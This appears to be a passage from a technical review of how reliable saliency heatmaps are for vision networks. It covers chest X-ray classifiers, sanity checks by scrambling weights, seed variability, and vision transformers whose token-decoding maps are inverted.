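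Heatmap similarity can therefore help predict transfer when the networks share an encoder design and the maps come from the same layer, but it is unreliable when the layer varies. This problem is common among methods for predicting transfer, and *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) compared many measures and found that their performance varied with the scenario.

### Eighteen public networks

The Taskonomy networks cannot show what happens when the architecture changes, so Song and colleagues also collected 18 networks published by other researchers. Ten are ImageNet classifiers: two VGGs, three ResNets, two Inceptions and three MobileNets. Four are inpainting networks, which fill in missing parts of a picture, and each was trained on a different collection of photographs. The other four estimate depth, segment images, find faces and align a 3D model to a face.

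When Song and colleagues grouped these networks by their heatmaps, the ImageNet classifiers tended to cluster despite their different architectures. Within that cluster, ResNet50 was closer to ResNet101 and ResNet152 than to the VGGs, MobileNets or Inceptions. The inpainting networks also tended to cluster, although one was trained on celebrity faces and another on photographs of places.

These results suggest that the similarity between networks' heatmaps depends mostly on the task, and that architecture has a smaller effect among networks with the same task. Zeng, Gong and Jiang make the stronger claim that architecture makes no difference.

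However, the clusters don't isolate the effect of the task. The ten classifiers also share their training photographs, and their maps all explain the layer just before the class scores, while the maps of the other eight networks explain convolutional layers further from the output. The four inpainting networks have the same architecture, so either the task or the architecture could explain why they cluster. One of them was trained on ImageNet, like the classifiers. If it clusters with the other inpainting networks, shared training photographs can't fully explain the clusters.

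A better test used a colourisation network that another group had built and trained. Song and colleagues compared its heatmaps with those of all 38 networks from the two experiments, and the closest match was Taskonomy's colourisation network. The chance of picking that network at random was 1 in 38. The result fits the idea that the task matters most, but it is a single case.

All of these are convolutional networks from the 2010s. The results might not carry over to vision transformers, whose tokens can draw on distant parts of the image from the first layer. In convolutional networks, Dwivedi and Roig found that the features of early layers were very similar for most of Taskonomy's tasks and differed more in deeper layers, so heatmaps traced from an early layer might make the tasks look more alike than Song and colleagues found.

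Taskonomy also has only one network per task, so there is no way to measure how much networks trained for the same task differ because of their random seeds. Dwivedi and Roig say that differences between the encoders can come only from the task, since the architecture and the photographs are the same, but the seeds can also cause differences.

Some of Dwivedi and Roig's results make this less worrying. They trained much smaller networks for 14 of the tasks, using photographs from a single building, and for each task ranked the others by how similar their features were. The rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.85 with those from the original networks, so the relations between tasks stayed largely the same with a new architecture and training run. That result concerns features, but one could test heatmaps by training a second depth network with a new seed and checking whether its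 maps resemble the first depth network's maps more than the fog network's maps do.

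## The same task learned again: new seeds and new architectures

Taskonomy has only one network per task, but radiology researchers have trained several networks to make the same diagnosis from chest X-rays and compared their heatmaps. If the task determines the heatmap, as Zeng, Gong and Jiang claim, these networks should highlight much the same areas even when their seeds or architectures differ.

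### Two training runs and two architectures

In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained InceptionV3 twice and DenseNet121 once to detect pneumonia. They drew maps with five methods and measured the Spearman correlation between the networks' maps. Across the two architectures, Grad-CAM, which they called "highly agnostic to model architecture", gave the most similar maps, and two versions of SmoothGrad gave the least similar.

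The group's larger study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), ranks a different method first. (The journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2021 without the "(Un)" in its title.) It covers 14,863 X-rays for pneumonia and 10,675 for pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. The classifiers for each disease performed about equally well, so differences in performance are unlikely to explain differences between their maps. This time the researchers compared eight methods by structural similarity.

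XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image instead of single pixels, agreed most across architectures on both diseases. SmoothGrad agreed least on pneumonia, and the plain input gradient least on pneumothorax. Grad-CAM had ranked first in the earlier study, whose five methods also included XRAI, but it lost first place when the researchers changed the measure and trained new networks.

The study also provides a chance level for map similarity, although the researchers calculated it for another purpose. They took 50 random pairs of X-rays, used the same trained network to make a map for each X-ray, and averaged the similarity between the two maps in each pair.

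| Method and disease | Two patients, one network | One patient, two InceptionV3 runs | One patient, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.646 | 0.836 | 0.754 |
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.631 | 0.643 | 0.487 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.315 | 0.270 | 0.184 |

The first row is the only one where two networks' maps of the same patient are clearly more alike than maps of different patients. For pneumothorax, XRAI's maps of the same patient from two training runs are barely more alike than its maps of different patients. With SmoothGrad, two networks' maps of the same patient are less alike than one network's maps of different patients. On pneumothorax, the two InceptionV3 runs score 0.176, compared with 0.314 for different patients.

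Each network may give its maps a characteristic texture, which would make two maps from the same network similar even when the patients differ. A score below the first column therefore doesn't mean that the regions the two networks highlight overlap less than they would by chance. The right baseline for the last column would compare InceptionV3's map of one patient with DenseNet121's map of another, and it would probably be lower.

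Arun and colleagues used a score of 0.5 as their lower threshold for agreement. Grad-CAM meets it across architectures on pneumonia. But Grad-CAM maps of unrelated patients already have an average similarity of 0.542 on that task, so two networks could meet the threshold without agreeing about any patient.

The upper benchmark was the agreement between two U-Nets trained to outline a pneumothorax, whose outputs had a structural similarity of 0.976. That is hard for a classifier's heatmaps to match, because a U-Net is trained on outlines drawn by people, while a classifier is trained only on whether the disease is present. Most of a U-Net's output is probably also blank, which raises the similarity.

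On pneumonia, each of the eight methods produced maps that agreed better between two InceptionV3 runs than between InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. For XRAI, agreement exceeded the level for unrelated patients by 0.19 between the two runs and by 0.11 between the two architectures. On pneumothorax, five methods showed the same pattern and both versions of SmoothGrad showed the opposite. This is some evidence that architecture makes a difference, and it fits the closer grouping of ResNets that Song and colleagues found among ImageNet classifiers.

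The two InceptionV3 runs were also not fully independent, because both began with weights already trained on ImageNet and only the final layer was new. Networks trained from random weights might agree even less.

### How much of Grad-CAM's agreement is coarseness?

Grad-CAM's grid has only 10 × 10 cells for both architectures. Averaging over a large area removes pixel-level noise, and a simple model shows how much that can matter.

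Suppose that the scores in a pixel-level map have a variance of 1. Of this, 0.08 comes from a pattern common to all chest X-rays, such as the position of the lungs, 0.02 comes from this patient's disease, and 0.90 is noise that differs between networks. Two networks' maps then correlate at 0.10 for the same patient and at 0.08 for different patients. Now average each map over blocks of 100 pixels, and suppose that the two patterns stay constant within a block. The variance of the noise falls from 0.90 to 0.009, and the correlations become

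same patient: (0.08 + 0.02) / (0.08 + 0.02 + 0.009) ≈ 0.92

different patients: 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02 + 0.009) ≈ 0.73.

Neither network has changed, but their agreement has risen from almost nothing to 0.92. Most of that agreement reflects where the lungs are. But the gap in agreement between matched and unmatched patients has also grown, from 0.02 to 0.18, so a coarse map can reveal real agreement as well as inflate the score.

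The chest X-ray results are consistent with this. On pneumonia, Grad-CAM maps of unrelated patients have a similarity score of 0.542, compared with 0.200 for plain gradient maps. Much of Grad-CAM's lead would therefore remain even if the two networks had been given X-rays of different patients. The earlier study's use of Spearman correlation probably also favored Grad-CAM, because faint background noise lowers the correlation for the finer maps.

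Coarseness could also lower the score. Arun and colleagues point out that a change in one of the 100 cells alters a large patch of the enlarged map. They compared each method at its own resolution, so their results can't separate these effects. A fair comparison would first average every method's map to the same 10 × 10 grid, then subtract the score for unrelated patients.

### Maps that survive scrambled weights

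Comparing maps from unrelated patients corrects for centring and coarseness, but two maps of the same X-ray can also agree because both trace its visible edges, even if the networks learned nothing in common. *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) includes a test that addresses this problem.

The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the output back toward the input. After each step, researchers redraw the map and compare it with the original. If the map looks the same even when every layer is random, it must reflect the image and the drawing method, not what the network learned. So if two trained networks produce such maps, their similarity is not evidence that the networks learned the same thing.

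Arun and colleagues, including Adebayo, ran the test on InceptionV3. They counted a method as passing if its final map resembled the original less than maps of different patients resemble each other. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals as it works backward through the network) and a combination of the two passed on both diseases. XRAI failed on both.

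XRAI's failure matters most here because its maps had agreed best between networks. On pneumothorax, its map from the trained network scored 0.814 against the one from the scrambled network, but only 0.643 against the one from the second trained network. Training InceptionV3 again therefore changed the map more than scrambling it did. One likely reason is that XRAI takes its regions from the image, so the same outlines appear in the map whatever the network has learned.

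On pneumonia, XRAI maps from two trained networks agreed at 0.836, compared with 0.723 for maps from a trained network and its scrambled version. The extra 0.11 could come from what the networks learned. But maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 agreed at 0.754, just 0.03 above the scrambled comparison.

Disease tends to appear in the same parts of the chest, so a map can match a radiologist's box without depending on anything the network found in that patient. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad's maps from the scrambled network matched the marked areas better than those from the trained network. An average of all the marked boxes in the training and validation sets, which ignores the individual X-ray, located pneumonia better than seven of the eight methods.

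### Criticism of the test, and a gentler version

Grad-CAM barely passed on pneumothorax, with a final score of 0.430 against a threshold of 0.435. If the reported spread of 0.106 is a standard deviation, an average over 50 pairs is uncertain by about 0.015, three times the margin by which it passed. Its pass on pneumonia, at 0.369 against a threshold of 0.542, is much more convincing.

A pass is also weak evidence that a map is right. Guided backpropagation fell below its threshold only when the last layer became random, and Arun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it partly reconstructs the image. Grad-CAM passes, but *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* finds that it can highlight parts of an image that the model doesn't use. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* reports that Grad-CAM maps changed as the researchers scrambled three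 networks, and infers that the maps give reliable insight into the diagnoses. The changes show that the maps depend on the networks' weights, but such maps can still mislead.

A method can also fail the scrambling test without being at fault. The input gradient is exact for any network, including a scrambled one. If its maps look alike before and after scrambling, as they did on pneumothorax, both networks may respond to the same edges. In that case the maps describe both networks correctly, but their similarity still can't be attributed to learning.

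Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) object in *COSE* that nobody can reliably predict how a map should change when a network's weights are altered by hand. They instead compared maps from copies of a network saved during ordinary training. As the network's accuracy rose, its Grad-CAM maps became more like those of the finished network. This shows that the maps depend on learning, without creating a network that no one would use.

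Their benchmark combines two properties. Consistency, C, is the average structural similarity of a network's maps before and after a change to the image that leaves the predicted class the same, such as a flip (which they undo in the map before comparing). Sensitivity, S, is the average of one minus the similarity in cases where the prediction changes, either because the image changed or because the map comes from an earlier stage of training. The final score is

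COSE = 2CS / (C + S).

A method that always produces the same map scores zero, because its sensitivity is zero. If maps had the same average similarity s whether or not the prediction changed, the score would be 2s(1 − s), which is at most 50%. A score above 50% therefore means the maps change more when the prediction changes.

The benchmark covers four architectures and five image collections. Grad-CAM scored highest of the seven methods, at 64.7%, and SmoothGrad scored 57.9%. The benchmark doesn't fully separate the network's effect on the map from the image's, because an image change large enough to alter the prediction may also alter the map directly.

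Grad-CAM did badly on a collection of bird species, scoring 44.0% for ResNet50 compared with 60.1% for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM highlights areas too broad to show small differences, such as those between two similar birds. They make the same point about changes in the network, so Grad-CAM may have looked independent of architecture partly because it misses small differences.

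### A hundred networks with nearly the same accuracy

Two training runs give little idea of how much maps vary between seeds. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared five versions of each network in a study of glaucoma, an eye disease. The versions came from cross-validation, so they also differed in their training images. For VGG19 and InceptionV3, the median correlation between two versions' maps was generally between 0 and 0.25. It was higher for ResNet50 and Xception, so some architectures may give steadier maps than others.

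In the largest controlled comparison, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (September 2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in chosen sources of randomness. In one pool only the starting weights varied, in another the order of the training data, and in a third the pattern of dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). In a fourth, all three varied.

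They repeated this on five datasets. Three are tables of numbers: measurements of spoken letters, handwritten digits reduced to 64 values each, and artificial waveforms. The other two, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), contain small images. They used a simple network with two hidden layers for the tables and a small ResNet for the images.

The researchers kept only networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best network's, at most three percentage points. They compared two networks' maps only for inputs where both gave the same answer, so that different answers could not explain different maps. They made the maps with the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP. For each pair of maps, they took the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 25% of scores and measured how much of one set was also in the other. The two sets are the same size, so unrelated maps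 should overlap by about the chosen percentage.

The networks often made the same prediction from different evidence. Changing the starting weights generally lowered the overlap more than changing the data order or dropout did, and changing everything at once lowered it about as much as changing the starting weights alone. The pattern was broadly the same for all four attribution methods. The effect of the starting weights suggests that the two X-ray classifiers' shared ImageNet weights may have made their maps more alike.

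On images, the starting weights had a weaker effect. The three sources of randomness gave more similar overlaps, though this doesn't mean that the maps agreed well. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar basic features whatever their starting weights. They also suggest that accidental agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values. But the expected accidental overlap is about 10% whether a map has 21 values or 3,072, and a larger map only makes the overlap less variable. The tables and images also used different architectures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the network.

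The predictions also varied, with at least two of the nearly equal networks giving different answers for up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images. An image counts toward this figure even if only one network among 100 differs from the rest, so pairs of networks can disagree much less often. Two networks that are each right 86% of the time can disagree on at most 28% of images.

Including networks with a wider range of accuracy hardly changed the overlap between image maps, so choosing only the most accurate networks would not have made their heatmaps agree. For the token-decoding maps of vision transformers, which the next section covers, a new seed can even reverse which parts of the image score highly.

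### The drawing method can reverse a comparison of architectures

Comparing architectures adds another difficulty, because a method of drawing maps may suit some architectures better than others. In the COSE benchmark, every method scored higher on average for transformers than for convolutional networks. *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, by Morrison, Mehra and Perer, shows how much this can change a conclusion. They drew Grad-CAM and XRAI maps for four ImageNet classifiers on 100 photographs and measured the maps' IoU with areas that people had marked as important.

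| Network | Type | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | transformer | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| CaiT | transformer | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet B6 | convolutional | 0.189 | 0.221 |

Swin is the closest to people when the maps are made with Grad-CAM and the furthest from them when the maps are made with XRAI. The network and the photographs are the same in both columns, so the reversal comes from the method. The choice of method could therefore determine whether a researcher concludes that Swin relies on the same parts of a photograph as people do.

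A smaller highlighted area explains only part of Swin's drop. The share of the highlighted area inside the human area also halves, from 0.511 with Grad-CAM to 0.255 with XRAI. The choice of layer may matter too, since Grad-CAM needs a network's "last layer", which Morrison and colleagues note is ambiguous.

Two networks can have similar scores in this table and still use different regions. Suppose people mark ten patches on an elephant. One network's map highlights four of them and six background patches, and another network's map highlights four of the other marked patches and six other background patches. Each map has an IoU of 4/16, or 0.25, with the human area, but the two maps don't overlap.

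Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, avoid layer-specific rules by asking every network the same thing: which small part of the image is sufficient to keep its output nearly unchanged? Their method, SEAMS, learns a mask that keeps some pixels and replaces the rest with blurred and distorted content from the same photograph. If x is the original image, x̃ the mixture and g the chosen output, the method searches for the mask that minimises

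‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖² + λα,

where α limits the size of the mask and λ sets the cost of making it larger. The first term also averages over random crops, shifts and colour changes, so that the chosen region doesn't work only by accident.

In tests of SEAMS on convolutional networks from the ConvNeXt family and several transformers, including ViT-B/16, DeiT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, different architectures often relied on different sufficient regions, even when the masks preserved the outputs about equally well. The masks stayed stable when the search started from different random values, so the differences are less likely to be accidents of the search.

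Two networks can differ in the smallest region they need to recognise an object and still be able to use the same evidence. Suppose one network can recognise a dog from its muzzle, using 5% of the pixels, or from its ears, using 6%. For another network, the muzzle takes 6% and the ears 5%. Their smallest masks don't overlap, although either network can recognise the dog from either part. Testing each network on the region that was sufficient for the other would show whether they need different evidence.

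For a single network, SEAMS also selects different regions depending on which output it has to preserve (the class probability, the summary of the whole image, or the patch tokens). So even with one method, an architecture doesn't have a single map to compare.

### Using one network's map in a clinic or an audit

If a classifier predicts a pneumothorax and its Grad-CAM map highlights the lower edge of the left lung, a clinician may take the map as a rough clue to what influenced this particular network, but it isn't good evidence that the air is there. Arun and colleagues found that the best heatmap method scored 0.224 for locating a pneumothorax, while a U-Net trained on outlines scored 0.404. They recommend using a network trained to locate the disease if the doctor needs to know its location.

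A map can also miss the disease and still correctly show what the network relies on. A chest tube is a strong sign of pneumothorax because it drains the trapped air, so a classifier may learn to rely on the tube. A map that highlights the tube would score badly against a radiologist's outline of the disease, but an auditor could see from it that the network might miss untreated patients. The auditor could test this suspicion without the map by covering the tube and checking whether the network's score falls.

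In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so that a commercial prototype's diagnostic performance fell by 8.6% while its heatmaps stayed the same. Experts also had difficulty identifying the altered images. A clinician could not have told from the heatmap that the diagnosis had become less reliable.

An auditor also cannot learn from a heatmap what evidence the next version of the network will use. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* compared five chest X-ray training runs that differed only in their starting weights, and the overlap between their heatmaps and the regions experts marked varied substantially. If the runs rely on different evidence, each heatmap may be accurate for its own network, but an approval based on heatmaps would apply only to the exact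 weights the auditor examined.

For claims about more than a single network, Apicella and colleagues recommend training several and reporting how often each input appears among the most important ones. If the lower edge of the lung ranks in the top 10% for 18 of 20 networks, an auditor has reason to think the data and the training procedure favour it. If it ranks that high for only three, a map from one of those three would have been misleading about the others. Apicella and colleagues also recommend treating cases on which good networks disagree strongly as uncertain, instead of presenting one unqualified explanation.

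Averages over many patients may be more stable than maps for single patients. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) rank the regions of each image by importance and combine the rankings across a test set. To check whether a disease classifier relies on signs of a patient's sex, they compare its ranking with the rankings from two other networks, one that predicts sex and a disease classifier trained on balanced data. They report that the correlations are stable across seeds. An auditor could use such a comparison to look for patterns in what a network relies on across patients, even if the map for any one patient would change after retraining.

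## Vision transformers whose maps are reversed by training

A new training run can shift the regions that a classifier's map highlights, as the chest X-ray studies found. For one kind of map, training can even swap the object and the background without changing the network's accuracy. Schaffer and colleagues found this with token decoding, which scores each patch token with the network's final step. A transformer can do well in training even if the patches showing an elephant don't score highest for "elephant". Many researchers assume they will, which is natural because the late layers of convolutional classifiers usually do line up with the predicted object.

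### Object patches against background patches

The test requires photographs in which people have outlined the object. Let S_obj be the average score of the patches inside the outline, and S_bg the average score of the patches outside it. A model's alignment is the share of photographs in which the object scores higher:

A = (photographs with S_obj > S_bg) / (all photographs).

Schaffer and colleagues call a model *aligned* if A is at least 66.7%, *inverted* if A is below 33.3%, and *unexplainable* in between.

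If a map had nothing to do with the object, A would be about 50%, so inverted maps are informative. If A is 2%, reversing the sign of every score gives a map that favours the object in about 98% of photographs. But someone who doesn't know to reverse the sign will conclude that the model ignores the elephant and relies on the grass.

Centring could also push A away from 50%, because a map that always scores low in the middle of the frame would look inverted. Schaffer and colleagues do not report a comparison with outlines from other photographs. A also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one.

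The survey covers photographs from PartImageNet++, in which objects are outlined. The table shows some of the results. "B", "S" and "L" stand for base, small and large, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels.

| Model | Trained on | A | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware | labels | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | labels | 92.2% | 95.6% |
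| DeiT-S/16 | labels | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | images, then labels | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| CLIP-B/16 | captions | 2.0% | not given |

Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, four were inverted and two were in between. Every image-and-text model was inverted, with A between 1.5% and 22.5%.

The two versions of ViT-B/16 have the same design, but one was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. That version is slightly more accurate on these photographs, yet its maps are reversed. The ordinary version was also trained on a larger collection of images before ImageNet, but this doesn't explain the gap, because a version trained on ImageNet alone scores 98.7%. The optimiser is a likely cause, but this isn't proven, because the training recipes may differ in other ways, such as how they alter the training images.

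Schaffer and colleagues also checked whether the inversion was an artefact of token length. A patch's class score depends on both the direction and the length of its token. When the direction gives a negative score, a longer token makes it more negative, so object patches could score lower just because their tokens are longer. Comparing directions alone barely changed A, which rose from 6.4% to 8.4% for the sharpness-aware network and fell from 1.4% to 1.3% for DeiT-S/16.

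The training loss was an obvious possible cause of the inversion in CLIP, because it compares each image with every caption in a batch. Schaffer and colleagues therefore trained a network of CLIP's design with the loss from a related model, SigLIP, which treats each image-caption pair separately. Its maps were still inverted, at 22.5%. A network of the same design, trained a similar amount on the same collection but with CLIP's loss, scored 5.7%, so the loss may affect how consistent the inversion is.

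They also conclude that more data and longer training strengthen the inversion, though the figures do not follow this trend consistently. For the large design trained on 80 million images, A fell from 12.1% to 2.5% as the number of training samples rose from 3 billion to 13 billion, then rose to 7.0% at 34 billion.

A middling value of A can hide two opposite patterns. In the last layer of DINOv2-L/14, maps for photographs of animals are in the unexplainable range, while maps for other photographs are aligned. One layer earlier, the animal maps are inverted and the others are unexplainable. The model's maps of cars and furniture are therefore a poor guide to its maps of dogs.

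### Object contrast and the training seed

Real models differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, so Schaffer and colleagues built artificial images. Each is 20 pixels wide and consists of random noise, with an 8 × 8 square at a random position as the object. For classifiers, the class determines the distribution of the square's pixel values. Contrastive models, which learn to match pairs as CLIP does, are given a list of numbers related to the square instead of a caption.

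The experiments covered 66 configurations of task difficulty for classifiers and 81 for contrastive models, with three seeds for each. Eleven of the 243 contrastive runs failed to converge and were excluded. The most important factor was the ratio of the object's per-pixel standard deviation to the background's. The object is hardest to separate from the noise when this ratio is 1.

| Object-to-background ratio | Classifiers tend to be | Contrastive models tend to be |
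|---|---|---|
| well below 1 | aligned | inverted |
| near 1 | unexplainable | aligned |
| well above 1 | inverted | inverted |

Contrastive training therefore doesn't necessarily invert a model's map, even though every real image-and-text model in the survey had an inverted map. Changing only the contrast between object and background can also invert a classifier's map. This is hard to apply to real photographs, where both the object and the background have structure that random noise lacks.

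The ratio affects which outcome is likely but does not determine it. In one contrastive configuration, the three seeds produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model. In another, with a ratio near 1, one seed produced an inverted model even though most models at that ratio were aligned. Some classifiers also varied across seeds, and in one configuration certain seeds produced maps aligned for some classes and inverted for others.

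Three seeds are too few to show how common such reversals are. If a configuration gave aligned maps in 80% of runs and inverted maps in the other 20%, all three seeds would agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, so about half of such configurations would look consistent. Most public models come from a single run, and a second run of CLIP or DeiT-S/16 might produce a different kind of map.

### One function, three maps

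To explain why training doesn't rule out the inverted maps, Schaffer and colleagues use a transformer small enough to work through by hand. Its "image" is a row of numbers, one for each patch. One patch holds an object and the rest hold random background.

In this example, an image has three patches and shows either a dog or a cat, which are equally common. Background values average 0, dog values average 1.18 and cat values average −1.18, all with a standard deviation of 1. The image's patch values are (1.77, 0.59, 0.59), and the first patch is the dog.

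The network first turns each value into evidence for each class, which is how many times more likely the value is for an object of that class than for background. The three patches give 4, 1 and 1 for "dog" and 1/16, 1/4 and 1/4 for "cat".

Since the object could be anywhere, the best possible classifier adds up the evidence from all patches. The totals are 6 for "dog" and 0.5625 for "cat", so the probability of a dog is 6/6.5625, or 91%.

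The attention layer computes these totals. Every token attends equally to all the tokens, so each receives the same total, multiplied by a number α that the weights determine. A residual connection then adds back what each token held before. The class token started with no evidence, so for "dog" it now holds 6α, while a patch token that started with evidence e holds e + 6α.

The final step divides by α and takes the logarithm. For the class token this gives log 6, whatever α is. For a patch token it gives

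log(6 + e/α).

(A constant that is the same for every patch has been left out.) A patch with more evidence for a dog gets a higher score if α is positive and a lower score if α is negative. The table shows the "dog" values just before the logarithm, which doesn't change their order.

| α | Class token | Dog patch | Each background patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 7 | aligned |
| −1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | inverted |
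| 1,000 | 6 | 6.004 | 6.001 | almost flat |

The "cat" total also stays the same, so all three networks give a 91% probability of a dog. They agree on every other image too. The training loss depends only on the class token's output, so it doesn't favor any of them.

The theorem generalises this to any number of patches and classes. On average, maps are aligned for every positive α and inverted for every α of −1 or below. Individual maps can differ because a background patch may resemble a dog more than the dog patch does. The map becomes flat as α grows in either direction. Values between −1 and 0 are excluded because the logarithm may not exist. At α = −0.5, for example, the dog patch would require the logarithm of 6 − 8 = −2.

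Real classifiers usually have no logarithm in their final step. Schaffer and colleagues show that removing it leaves the predicted class unchanged and allows all three kinds of map. The only loss is that the network no longer outputs exact probabilities.

The scale of the units in the Taskonomy encoders was similarly free to vary. In the toy network, the factor α can also be negative, so it can reverse a map.

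### Gradients and occlusion stay the same

The input gradient and occlusion depend only on a network's outputs, so they give identical maps for all these networks. In the example, the gradient of the "dog" score is about 0.78 at the dog patch and 0.20 at each background patch, whatever α is. Setting the dog patch to 0 lowers the score by 0.88, compared with 0.09 for a background patch. Both maps are therefore highest at the dog patch, even in the network whose token-decoding map is inverted.

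The theorem therefore limits what one can conclude from maps read from a network's internals, but not from heatmaps based on its outputs. It proves the reversal only for token decoding. The attention weights in this toy network are equal for all tokens and don't change with α, so an attention map would be uniform even though the answer depends mostly on one patch.

Opposite token-decoding maps therefore don't show that two networks rely on different pixels. The maps of the two ViT-B/16 networks could have a strongly negative Spearman correlation even if both networks use the same parts of the elephant. But the two networks don't compute exactly the same function, so their gradient maps may also differ somewhat. Comparing their occlusion maps would show how much of the reversal reflects a difference in what the networks respond to.

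Schaffer and colleagues acknowledge the proof's limits. The toy network has one attention layer and one-dimensional images with a single object patch. Its tokens also need at least one more dimension than there are classes, while real transformers are often narrower relative to the number of classes. The proof shows that an optimal network can have any of the three kinds of map, but not which kind a real network will have. They also did not study gradient-based methods.

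Another limitation is that the toy network's map uses patch tokens that the training loss never affects. In most real models, the loss also never affects the last layer's patch tokens, so the survey mainly used the second-to-last layer. When Schaffer and colleagues also decoded the last layer of these models, each model stayed in the same category. They recommend checking the direction of each model's maps before relying on them.

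### Attention under six kinds of training

Attention weights also come from inside the network, and training affects them too. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six networks with the ViT-B/16 design. One was trained with labels and another, CLIP, with captions. DINO and MoCo were trained without labels to recognise different views of the same image, and MAE and BEiT were trained to fill in missing parts of an image.

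Walmer and colleagues averaged the class token's attention over 5,000 photographs for each attention head. In the later layers of DINO and MoCo, the averages were blobs in the middle of the frame. The researchers explain that these heads tend to focus on the main object, which photographers usually put in the centre. The attention in MAE and BEiT was more varied. In the later layers of the networks trained on labels or captions, attention instead fell on a few scattered positions, in patterns that recurred across heads and layers and had no apparent connection to the scene.

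Attention averaged over thousands of photographs can't show whether a network attends to objects or to the centre of the image. Walmer and colleagues also measured the IoU between the object's outline and the patches that held 60% of the attention in each photograph. In all six networks, the overlap levelled off around layers 3 to 6. It then dropped in the networks trained on labels or captions, at about the depth where the scattered patterns began. These figures use the best head in each layer, so they are higher than a typical head's would be.

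The label-trained network classified best from its last layer, with 83.8% accuracy, so the scattered patterns didn't mean that the later layers were failing. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the network has finished processing the scene by this stage and uses these layers to compute its answer. The six networks also differ in their training images, so the training objective may not be the only cause of the patterns.

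Two internal maps can therefore give opposite impressions of much the same network. A label-trained ViT-B/16 seems to ignore the object if judged by its late attention weights, but token decoding shows that such a network favours the object in 98.4% of photographs.

### A map of the background and a test with covered patches

A third internal map gives a different result from the other two. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its token and the class token's final output, then counted how often the highest-scoring patch fell inside a human-drawn box around the object. For convolutional networks, which have no class token, they used the average of the features instead.

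| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| labels | 68.4% | 42.7% |
| DINO, no labels | 71.1% | 45.3% |
| captions | 53.9% | 39.8% |

The transformers do worse under all three kinds of training. The chance that a random patch falls inside the box equals the share of the image the box covers, so if the boxes are large, much of the transformers' score could be due to chance.

DINO's transformer does poorly here although its attention picks out objects well. The label-trained result and the 98.4% from token decoding can both hold because the two tests measure different things. Suppose four object patches each score 5, nineteen background patches each score 1, and one background patch scores 9. The object's average is 5 and the background's is 1.4, so the map counts as aligned even though its highest-scoring patch is in the background. One test also scores patches against the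 class's weights, while the other uses the class token.

Shi and colleagues then covered patches of the input photograph to test which ones a label-trained ViT-B/16 relied on. Covering up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not lower its accuracy, but starting with the lowest-scoring lowered it by as much as 60%. The network's answer therefore depended on the low-scoring patches, which mostly showed the object. This network, trained on real photographs, has the same kind of disagreement between an internal map and the network's behaviour that is possible in the toy transformer.

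Their explanation is that attention spreads information about the object into the many background tokens, and the class token picks it up there. To test this, they limited a smaller transformer's attention to nearby patches. The top patch then fell inside the box in 59.8% of photographs, up from 50.1%, but accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%. The result fits the explanation, although a change this large may have altered the network in other ways.

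They also changed how the class token forms during training, so that it averages only patch features that change little when smoothed. This raised the label-trained transformer's score from 42.7% to 55.1% and DINO's to 69.7%. Training can therefore make this kind of map either more or less misleading.

### Tokens that stop describing their patch

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had vectors roughly ten times the usual length. These tokens appear mostly in uniform areas, such as plain background, and show up in attention maps as isolated bright spots.

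To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. The models identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% of the time from a long one. Long tokens were better for recognising the type of aircraft in a photograph, giving 79.1% accuracy compared with 17.1% for ordinary tokens. The class token gave 87.3%.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" concludes that the network discards the contents of patches it doesn't need and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image. In a photo of an aircraft, a bright spot on the sky may therefore mark where the network stores information about the aircraft, even though the sky itself contributed little.

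Whether the long tokens appear depends on the model's size and training. In DINOv2, they appeared only in the three largest of six sizes, and only after a third of the training. They also appeared in DeiT-III, which was trained on labels, and OpenCLIP, which was trained on captions, but not in the original DINO. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which parts of the training cause them.

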